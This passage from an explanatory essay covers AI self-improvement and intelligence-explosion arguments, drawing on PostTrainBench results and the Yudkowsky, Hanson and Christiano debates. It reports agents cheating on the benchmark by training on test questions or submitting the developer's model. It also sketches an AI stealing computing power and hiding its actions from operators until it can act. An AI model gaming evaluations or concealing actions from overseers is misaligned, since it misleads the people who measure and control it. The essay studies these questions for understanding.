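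Rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the underlying model, whereas building a real successor would normally require training a model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of that work, *post-training*, which turns a newly trained *base model* into a useful assistant. A base model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. An agent gets a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one powerful chip, but no training data or starter code. The benchmark uses four base models, each with at most about 4 billion parameters, and seven target tests ranging from arithmetic to health advice.

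Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, give scores for newer agents from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has stronger protections against cheating. Successive Claude models make the clearest comparison across generations:

| Who did the post-training | Benchmark version | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 1.0 | 7.5 |
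| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 33.8 |
| The models' developers | 1.0 | 51.1 |

From Opus 4.5 onward, each new model added five or six points. The change of version makes the comparison inexact. The table also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may well do better. Still, the scores show no jump from failure to success.

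The early points were also easy to gain. The base models score 18.1 without any training when they are shown a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers correctly. Getting close to 50 probably requires harder methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If so, the steady rise in scores could slow, or it could speed up if a system masters those methods.

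Scores vary widely by task around this average. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol training one of the base models. At function calling, which means writing correct instructions for other software, the model it trained scored 93.5, against 84.0 for the developer's own version. In creative writing, its model scored 13.6, against 49.2 for the developer's version. The function-calling comparison favors the agent in one way, because it trained for a single test, while the developer wanted a model that was good at many things. But the agent had only ten hours of chip time, and official post-training takes thousands.

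Some agents also cheated. Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, triggered 12 warnings in 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions or close copies of them. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, abandoned its own training and submitted the developer's finished model. When the benchmark's automatic judge catches such a run, it replaces the run's score with the base model's. In a loop without that judge, the apparent improvement would carry over into the next generation.

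These experiments don't measure break-even, because the agents are large models and the models they train are far weaker. An agent that matched the developers' score would have done a small version of one stage of AI development as well as people do, but it would not have designed or trained the base model. Low scores are more informative, because an agent that struggles to post-train a 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to build its own equal alone. However, the ten-hour limit makes the agents look somewhat less capable than they would with more time.

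Gao and colleagues also tried to teach a model to do post-training. They built 281 practice environments, recorded stronger models working in them, and trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on the better recordings. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up. The number of cases in which it completed a training run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28.

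The choice of recordings mattered a lot. On a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means as good as the developer's version, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 before this training. It scored 31 after training on recordings that showed good working habits, 26 on recordings that ended in a better model, and 53 on recordings that met both conditions. Each figure comes from one choice of training data, so the exact differences may not hold up, but the pattern fits what Song and colleagues found about judging answers.

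This result weakens the idea of a critical level on a single scale of general capability. A fairly small open model more than doubled its score on a successor-building task after training on 1,240 examples, with no change in its size. Stronger models produced the examples, so the model did not improve unaided. But developers can evidently improve this skill deliberately, and a system's general capability may be a poor guide to how close it is to break-even.

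Gao and colleagues did not let the improved model train its own successor, which they name as future work. A convincing test would have the model collect its own practice runs, select among them without a stronger teacher and train a new copy of itself. If the copy scored above 30.0, the model would have passed break-even for this one skill. In the results from Song and colleagues and from *The Trinity*, most of the gains came before the third generation, which suggests looking closely at the third and fourth generations.

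## The argument for a critical threshold

In most of these experiments, a system improved something for a few rounds and then slowed down. Some AI theorists expect weak systems to slow down like this, but think that above some level of competence, improvements will lead to further improvements without human help. The idea began as a comparison with nuclear reactors.

### From Turing's pile to Good's explosion

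Turing (1950) discussed Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding once and falling quiet. Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical and may develop one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

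Turing did not claim to have a convincing argument, and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The passage is also about ideas rather than machines, and a mind that is supercritical in his sense has many thoughts but may not be able to build a better mind.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, added that step. In a lecture, Good (1959) suggested that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected the change to be sudden because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". The world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favored more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people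 time to adapt.

Later developments have weakened his reason for expecting suddenness. Language models and coding agents became useful to many people while still depending on people to build their successors. Developers therefore have a reason to build and improve systems at every level below the critical size, if such a size exists.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version of the argument that later writers usually quote. An *ultraintelligent machine* is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

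Good thought the gap between human intelligence and ultraintelligence was small. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

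Good's argument relies heavily on his definition. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything is by definition a better designer than the people who designed it. But this doesn't establish how far below that level the process could begin, or whether it would begin abruptly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the similar point that Good's argument gives a sufficient condition for very fast progress, and that people who accept it can still disagree about everything that happens before AI meets that condition.

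### What k measures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will improve explosively. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses a nuclear reactor to explain what "critical" means. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before, and if k is above 1, each is larger.

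On December 2, 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made critical reaction. Their pile was built from uranium and graphite bricks. Each new layer raised k, because a neutron had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, so as the team added layer 57, they put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled at a new height. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

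A short sum explains why the level settled at first. Suppose an outside source adds 100 neutrons in every generation. Each batch of 100 leads to 100k neutrons in the next generation, 100k² in the one after, and so on, so the total settles at

100/(1 − k).

The total settles at 200 when k is 0.5, 1,000 when k is 0.9 and 10,000 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 it no longer settles, and above 1 it grows even if someone removes the source.

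In AI research, human researchers correspond to the source, and k is the average number of further improvements that AI systems derive from each improvement. With k at 0.9, each human improvement leads to ten improvements in total, although progress would die out if the people left. So AI can speed up research a great deal before the process becomes critical. If k rises in small steps, observers will see the speed-up coming. If a single discovery takes k from 0.3 to 1.5, they will get almost no warning, because at 0.3 each human improvement leads to only about 1.4 in total.

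In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,160 generations to double. Most neutrons are *prompt*, meaning they appear at the moment an atom splits. About 0.6% are *delayed*, because they come from the later breakdown of short-lived fission products. Counting only prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could sustain itself only with the help of the delayed ones. The delay stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second, which gives the doubling time of two minutes.

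If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons in the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times faster with almost the same k, because each generation would have been shorter. In a nuclear weapon, prompt k may be around 2.3, so the number of neutrons more than doubles in a single generation.

Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. Gains are prompt if a system can reinvest them immediately, for example by rewriting its code or renting more servers, and delayed if it has to wait for a new chip factory. He points out that an investment returning 100 times its value in a year is far worse than one that grows by 0.1% every hour. Compounded over a year, the hourly gain multiplies the investment by about 6,300.

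Yudkowsky also warns that he isn't arguing by analogy, and that the pile is only a simple process to start from. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict the critical layer, but nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an AI system. A capable AI system might also look for a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium can't work around a cadmium rod. For that reason Yudkowsky thinks economics is a better guide than physics.

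Another difference is that improvements to an AI system change k, whereas the neutrons in a pile running at low power leave it more or less the same. Improvements raise k by making the system better at finding further improvements, and lower it by using up the easiest ones. AI progress could therefore become critical and later stop being critical.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky uses k to describe three possible futures. In the *intelligence fizzle*, k is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If w units of work yield a gain of log(w), reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In this future, engineers can build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already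 been made, a million copies of the AI accomplish little more than one, and it is cheaper to produce people than such AIs.

In the *intelligence combustion*, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI systems take over a growing share of the work and growth gradually speeds up, but no single system makes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, an economist who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

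In the *intelligence explosion* scenario, prompt k is well above 1. The first system to reach this point rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery. But AlphaFold, a specialized system from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without any such explosion beforehand.

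Yudkowsky thinks the explosion is the most likely of the three. The argument for it has three premises. The first is that early systems can improve only parts of their own design, so they run out of improvements to make. The second is that, at some level of competence, improvements start to lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. The third is that progress from then on needs no people and is much faster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubts the argument, described it in much this way in 2022.

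### Early systems run out of gains

On this view, an early AI system is much faster and cheaper than people at some parts of AI design and useless at others. It quickly improves the parts it can, then stalls because the rest still depends on human work. An optimizing compiler, which turns source code into fast machine instructions, is a simple example. Engineers can run it on its own code to make it faster, but this doesn't make it better at optimizing, so running it on itself again achieves nothing new.

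The experiments with self-rewriting agents fit this premise and the fizzle equally well. When a system stalls, we learn that its own k is too low, but not whether a stronger system's k would be above 1. Steady progress in computer chips has required ever larger investment, which is a reason for doubt, because an AI system that keeps studying how to improve itself might face the same problem.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against steeply diminishing returns is human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier, more apelike *Australopithecus*, and the whole process did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. Natural selection has no foresight and changed little as a process over this period, yet it kept producing worthwhile improvements to the brain.

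This is good evidence against the strict version of the fizzle, in which every gain requires exponentially more hardware, but weaker evidence against milder diminishing returns. Yudkowsky says selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, so similar gains in similar times may have required increasing selection pressure. He also accepts that what was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and vice versa.

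He considers the possibility that many self-improving systems will get stuck at the same level, somewhere below the general intelligence of a mouse, because the next step is exceptionally hard and the steps after it are easy. Stalled systems would then be a bad sign, because the first one to get past that level would be especially worrying. He has little confidence in this idea, but he thinks it leads to a distinctive prediction, since he would not otherwise expect very different systems to stall at the same level.

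### Gains begin to feed further gains

Yudkowsky predicts that any self-improving system will face "bottleneck or breakthrough". Suppose a system starts with 100 improvements, and each improvement leads to k more on average. If k stays at 0.9, the fiftieth round yields less than one improvement. If k stays at 1.1, it yields about 11,700. Progress stays steady only if k stays very close to 1. In a 2008 passage quoted in the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky calls this narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole" and says a law of diminishing returns is unlikely to keep k within it. Some systems might seem to improve slowly and steadily, but he expects them to occupy a small range and to be on their way out of it.

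The world economy seems to be a counterexample, since its growth has neither died out nor exploded for a long time. He replies that human brains did the work throughout, and brains hardly changed. Once the researchers themselves are improving, he sees no reason for growth to follow the same curve.

That is a fair reply, but as Yudkowsky notes, the dichotomy applies only to systems without outside help. AI developers help their systems constantly and have no reason to stop. When k is 0.5, a laboratory gets two improvements for every one that its people make, and progress neither dies out nor explodes. As the developers raise k, they can take a system through the supposedly narrow range at any pace.

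The argument for a sudden breakthrough also assumes that k jumps. The essay argues that such a jump would be unusual, because most technologies combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved gradually, through the arquebus and the musket to the rifle. Powered flight arrived more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly for a deeper reason, which is that a bomb missing one essential part is mostly useless.

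Enormous effort already goes into AI, so lack of effort can't explain a jump there, and anyone arguing for a threshold has to show that AI resembles the bomb. A very capable system's ability to improve itself doesn't show this, because slightly less capable systems could presumably speed up research slightly less. This objection seems right as a default. A discovery could still greatly raise k, but anyone who predicts one needs a reason specific to AI. In Christiano's rival picture, there is no such jump, and k passes 1 well before progress becomes dramatic.

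### Progress without people, on a shorter timescale

Once gains sustain themselves, Yudkowsky expects them to come much faster than human progress ever has. An AI system could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain, speeding up its neurons and rewriting the way it thinks. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to make these changes to themselves.

He lists what a very fast explosion would require. The system must make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computing power that it already has or can obtain quickly. It must also be able to keep reinvesting those gains until it is far better than people at solving problems, then turn that advantage into power in the physical world.

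The assumption about computing power looks the weakest, because improvements need testing as well as invention. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which only rewrote its scaffold, needed roughly four hours for each round. Training a new leading model takes much longer, and building chip factories takes years. These delays slow progress in the same way that delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. If k is below 1 for rewriting code alone, and exceeds 1 only with new training runs or chips, progress can't go much faster than the training runs and factories allow.

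Hanson objected that no project could do all this alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about it in 2008 ("foom" is slang for an explosive takeoff). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He observed that tools often improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that were large enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

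The closest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

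Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked what he called *recursivity*, which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work or changes its own structure. A better text editor helps an engineer write but doesn't improve anyone's brain. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AI systems should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

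They also disagreed about how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky's report compares two cases. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%, because a country that is behind can import knowledge more easily than others can create it. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans, because human genes did not reach them. If laboratories keep their methods secret and their systems are too different to share parts, AI will resemble the second case, and a lead of seven days could become decisive. If systems exchange code freely, the whole economy may improve rapidly with no single project far ahead.

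Yudkowsky leaned toward a single winner, mainly because he expected such large returns. The rapid progress of open-source chess programs and Hanson's arguments had made him take the other outcome more seriously. After a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural change powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominant within a few weeks (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). In a later passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson adds that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research.

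Engelbart's failure is better evidence about teams whose tools improve than about teams whose members improve. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights is harder to answer, since AI systems have also needed much data, code and experience from outside any one laboratory. But his objection is mostly about who would benefit from the improvements. As in Burtsev's model, an economy can pass k = 1 even if no single system in it does. Widely shared improvements are not reassuring in the case of a mild system, because published methods and cheap tools let any system build a more capable successor than it otherwise could.

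### Where an explosion might start

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion needs far less than Good's starting point, a machine better than everyone at everything. Natural selection can't write a computer science paper, but it produced human intelligence by brute force, searching through something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers have tried far fewer designs but understand much more about each. An AI system might start an explosion with less insight than engineers and less search than evolution, because it can immediately use each improvement to look for the next.

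Yudkowsky treats each new combination of insight and search as a trial. Every trial so far has failed to start an intelligence explosion, and he suggests using Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of success from this record. After 50 failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1 in 52 chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the next 50 succeeds is about a half. The calculation assumes that we know nothing except the record, so it is a reason to take the possibility seriously but not evidence of a threshold.

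AI systems may be unable to help build stronger successors until they are good at computer science, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice. If so, people must do nearly all the work until AI can compete with human computer scientists.

For an upper limit, Yudkowsky imagines a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with von Neumann's ability that can explore computer science more deeply and broadly than all earlier AI designers. If that system can't build anything better than itself, people can't either. His median guess for the starting point is much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm (a program that searches by mutation and selection) but significantly less than the fast parallel von Neumann.

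The upper limit is convincing for break-even, since a system that surpasses its designers in every relevant way should be able to match their work. It is less convincing for criticality, because later gains could still shrink, as in Chalmers's series. At the lower end, coding agents have far surpassed any compiler without starting an intelligence explosion, so a very early start now looks unlikely for systems built with current methods.

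Yudkowsky places the starting point for self-improvement higher for projects that put safety first. Such a project might require its system to prove, before changing its own code, that the change preserves its goals. The system would then need more skill in computer science before it could improve itself at all, which would give less careful competitors an advantage.

### A threshold in general intelligence

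One argument for a threshold doesn't depend on self-improvement. In 2008 Yudkowsky also pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who share about 95% of our DNA but have no science or industry. He thought this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last piece is in place.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in 2022 that the threshold that matters is the first one AI crosses. He said this could be the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, the one for self-improvement, or one that nobody has foreseen. The self-improvement threshold might come first in a system with a clean, understandable design. Current systems are large and opaque, which makes them harder to rewrite, so he thought self-improvement might not matter until AI was already dangerous for other reasons. He also said that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused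 these thresholds in the past.

A jump of this kind could make a mild system able to build stronger successors while k is still below 1. General intelligence is useful for AI research, so a system that suddenly became much better at science in general would also become much better at building successors, even if it had not improved itself.

The usual reply, made in the LessWrong essay, is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than scientific ability. It favored intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, mainly when intelligence helped in social competition. Chimpanzees' inability to do science therefore doesn't show what selecting for scientific ability would have produced. Such selection, sustained over the whole period, might have produced gradually better scientists. Developers do train AI systems directly for programming and mathematics, which makes a sudden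 jump in those skills less likely. The reply is weaker for abilities that nobody trains for or measures.

Yudkowsky discusses two possible sources of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Individual humans are cleverer, and humans can pass on and accumulate knowledge, which may have been a one-time gain. Present AI systems already learn from a large part of what people have written. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, AI may already have received much of that gain.

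Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, argued that one general ability makes many sciences possible at once. Humans did not evolve separate mental equipment for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, and these fields appeared within a few decades or centuries of one another. He would therefore be extremely surprised if a general method could produce an AI as good as people at astrophysics but not one as good as people at biochemistry. He added that inventing a new field is a step from nothing to something, that scientific understanding often arrives in a sudden "click", and that one discovery can make others possible. If AI reaches many such thresholds at about the same time, their combined effect could be very large even if each would be manageable alone.

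The history of science supports only part of this argument. It suggests that the sciences draw on a common ability, but human brains had hardly changed for tens of thousands of years before modern science began. In the last few centuries of that period, people learned more, developed better mathematics and instruments, and changed how they worked together. The near-simultaneous rise of the sciences is therefore better evidence for a threshold in accumulated knowledge and methods than for one in individual intelligence.

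## The argument that AI contributes by degrees

Paul Christiano doubts that any of these thresholds will matter much. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems will eventually build their own successors and that progress will then be extremely fast. But he expects them to reach that point by taking on a growing share of ordinary AI research alongside people, so that no single step starts a chain reaction. He made this case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, and defended it against Yudkowsky in two online conversations in September 2021. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the first conversation with Yudkowsky's section-by-section reply to the essay.

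### One job among many

Christiano notes that making AI better is one of many jobs people do, so an AI system about as capable as people should overtake them at AI research at roughly the time it overtakes them at other work. Its abilities will be uneven, though. In 2022 he guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research.

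In his older writing, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI systems to become capable of AI research early. Human brains have areas devoted to vision but none devoted to code, so people may be bad programmers for their level of intelligence, and a machine designed for programming could be far better at it. Christiano replied that the AI systems that actually write code learned to do so from human examples and use human tools in a human style.

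Christiano was answering Soares and Bensinger. Their *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) defended MIRI's long interest in self-improvement as a conservative argument that AI would one day far exceed people. Christiano thought this did not address the disagreement. He wanted to know why anyone expected AI to be so much better at AI research than at everything else.

Christiano's case also relies on a slightly worse AI coming first and already being useful. People can usually build a crude version of something before a good one, and a crude AI researcher would still be worth a lot of money. So before an AI transforms AI research, a weaker one should speed it up considerably, and before that an even weaker one should speed it up a little. He thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

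People and AI also complement each other, because each can do parts of the work that the other does badly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the human labor behind each discovery shrinks to a few seconds as AI improves, so that the final drop to zero changes very little. The essay also argues that an AI could do two-thirds of AI research without being able to do all of it, just as interns probably do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a brilliant professor for some problems.

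Progress could still jump at the end even if AI and human work are complementary. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person a month, and AI can do some of them in almost no time. Automating five stages makes the project twice as fast and automating nine makes it ten times as fast, but automating the tenth removes the limit. *Takeoff speeds* argues that people will be improving the output only modestly by the time they leave, so their departure won't remove a bottleneck. That is right if AI tools first cut the last stage from a month to a week and then to a day, but progress will jump if the stage still takes a month until AI can do all of it. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's answer poorly described how machines replaced horses on the road or people at Go.

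### The pace at the handover

Christiano's most distinctive claim is that AI will take over most of the research on improving AI when it becomes about as fast at that research as people are. Suppose people and AI systems work on improving AI separately, and human research doubles AI's usefulness every year. If the AI researchers start out slower and speed up, they overtake people when they can also produce a doubling in about a year. Christiano asked why they would overtake people only when they could do it in ten seconds. He compared this with human culture, which he thinks overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory that happened.

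If AI and people are equally fast at the handover, together they work twice as fast as people alone, and the next doubling takes six months. In the second conversation, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano sketches this sequence: a doubling every year for several years, then one in six months, then one in three months.

He also suggested asking how long any given AI system would take to set off an intelligence explosion if it worked alone. His rough guess was that this time halves every year. Two years is about 8,800 times as long as two hours, so about 13 halvings separate a system that needs two years from one that needs two hours. At one halving a year, the slower system would appear about 13 years earlier and finish about 11 years before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than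 two years earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would take to set off an intelligence explosion, and Christiano accepted that this was probably the main disagreement. For weak systems the time is infinite, because they would never set one off. As systems become more capable, Yudkowsky expects the time to drop from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expects it to drop to something very long and then keep falling.

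Christiano accepts that there is a threshold, since he agreed that some minimum ability is necessary for an intelligence explosion. He also agreed that GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, would never set one off however long it ran. He thought AI would probably reach the minimum quite easily, and that nobody would build a system just above it, because the project would be large and the result uselessly slow. Such a system would have passed break-even, but each generation would take so long that people would go on doing the research.

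### A model with people and AI

A reader of the debate proposed a simple model in which both contribute. Let a be AI's capability, h the progress that people make each year, and g the yearly progress that AI adds for each unit of capability it already has. Then

da/dt = h + ga.

With h = 1, g = 0.1 and capability starting at zero, the model gives these results:

| Capability a | Year reached | Yearly progress from people | Yearly progress from AI | AI's share |
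|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 24.0 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

As AI goes from a minor helper to doing nearly everything, the pace of progress rises steadily by about 10.5% a year. That growth rate doesn't change when AI reaches half the work, at which point progress is exactly twice as fast as people would manage alone.

The model also explains why Christiano thinks that k passes 1 without anyone noticing. Each unit of capability adds 0.1 units a year while it stays useful. If it stays useful for 20 years, it leads directly to two more units, so k is 2. In the model itself, capability never stops being useful. The essay on Astral Codex Ten similarly says that AI research has no equivalent of neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is critical in some sense.

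If everyone stopped working on AI when capability reached 1, the AI systems would keep making progress indefinitely, but at a tenth of the pace that people had managed without AI. Capability would take almost seven years to double, compared with about ten months if people had stayed. Nobody would give up human researchers for such slow progress, so people can still do most of the work for years after the process becomes self-sustaining. Christiano therefore does not regard crossing k = 1 as a significant event.

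But the model keeps g the same at every level of capability, which is the point in dispute. If g were zero until capability reached 50 and then became 0.1, the yearly pace would jump from 1 to 6. If g became 2 instead, the pace would jump to 101. Yudkowsky in effect expects a jump of this kind, and no equation can show whether it will happen.

Another reader compared Yudkowsky's idea to a steam locomotive with one part missing. The locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the part, and then it accelerates to full speed. A third reader objected that early steam engines were weak and wasteful pumps. Engineers had to improve on Savery's engine, then Newcomen's, then Watt's before an engine could move its own weight.

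Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model but thought its form somewhat implausible. He expects doubling times to keep shrinking after the handover, whereas in this equation they settle at about seven years.

### How gradual progress can be very fast

In the table, AI's share takes 23 years to rise from 9% to 91%. That time equals 2.3 divided by g, so if g were ten times as large, the same rise would take 2.3 years, and the curve would still have no kink. The absence of a threshold therefore does not determine how long the change takes.

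Progress is even faster with Christiano's own numbers. If successive doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, ten of them fit into less than a year and multiply AI's usefulness by about a thousand. Limits on chips, experiments or ideas would presumably stop the sequence eventually, but it starts with only a doubling of the pace. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson with a similar result. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes far better than people within another year.

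"Slow takeoff", the usual name for Christiano's view, is misleading because even a slow takeoff would be a huge break with the past. He defines it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, whereas at present a doubling takes about 25 years. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that AI could easily go from a tiny share of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years. He also sees a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact on the world to changing it beyond recognition in only months. He denies that being "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold, because he expects AI systems to become gradually better at improving themselves.

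### Precursors that exist and don't matter

Yudkowsky's main reply is that a slightly worse system may well come first and make no difference. An almost critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first critical one. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first airplane were not airplanes that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. In each case people can find a precursor in hindsight, but it had little effect on the world.

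He thinks Christiano too readily assumes that a small gap in technology means a small gap in ability, and that a small gap in ability means a small gap in impact. A system might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one and have far less than 95% of its ability. A small gap in ability can also make a large difference to impact. He considers a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations almost worthless, because nobody will allow it on the road. An AI has reason to do nothing suspicious if it can hide 95% of its actions from its operators, but has reason to act once it can hide all of them.

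Some of these examples are about impact rather than competence. The AI in the last one could have improved by tiny steps and still surprised everyone, because its willingness to act changed. That is a good reason not to rely on visible effects for warning, but it isn't evidence that the ability to build successors arrives suddenly.

Christiano answered that inventions usually start small and become important only after many people have worked on them. The Wright brothers' airplane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then there was an aircraft industry. Even the atomic bomb, which he treated as the limit of how sudden an invention could be, took years and tens of billions of dollars. The country that built it accounted for roughly a third of the world's spending on munitions.

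They argued longest about Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The AI company DeepMind then built a program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five. Christiano first put the program five or six years ahead of the trend. After rechecking the figures, he raised this to about ten and agreed that the difference was large.

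His explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large, well-funded team took it up. He expects such jumps to become rarer in AI as spending grows, because competitors will already have found the easy gains.

Yudkowsky didn't think that money would cover every promising path, because inventors often build odd prototypes in parts of a big field where few others are looking. The Wright brothers spent far less on flight than the world was spending on other ways to travel. Similarly, even if AI were a trillion-dollar industry, someone could spend $1 billion on the method that matters before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano's argument is strongest if the method lies where people are already looking. Laboratories now openly try to automate their own research, which makes a neglected path less likely but doesn't rule one out.

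Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep early AI out of the economy, so that little would change until AI was strong enough to bypass the rules. Cotra and Christiano replied that software, chip design, manufacturing and data centers face few such barriers. But Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later started using it. The unused ability would build up in the meantime.

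Yudkowsky rejected the idea that mediocre self-improvers must come long before great ones, because in a feedback loop k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 lead to hugely different results. That is true over enough generations. After 10,000 generations, one improvement leads to about 22,000 in the latest generation if k is 1.001 and to practically none if k is 0.999. After 100 generations, however, the numbers are 1.11 and 0.90. If people add one new improvement in every generation, the hundredth generation contains about 105 improvements in one case and 95 in the other, and nobody could tell which process was critical.

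Whether the change in the example is abrupt therefore depends on how long a generation takes. If it takes a minute, 10,000 generations pass in a week and Yudkowsky is right that the change would be abrupt. If it takes a month, 100 generations last more than eight years, long enough for people to raise k further and for the change to look gradual.

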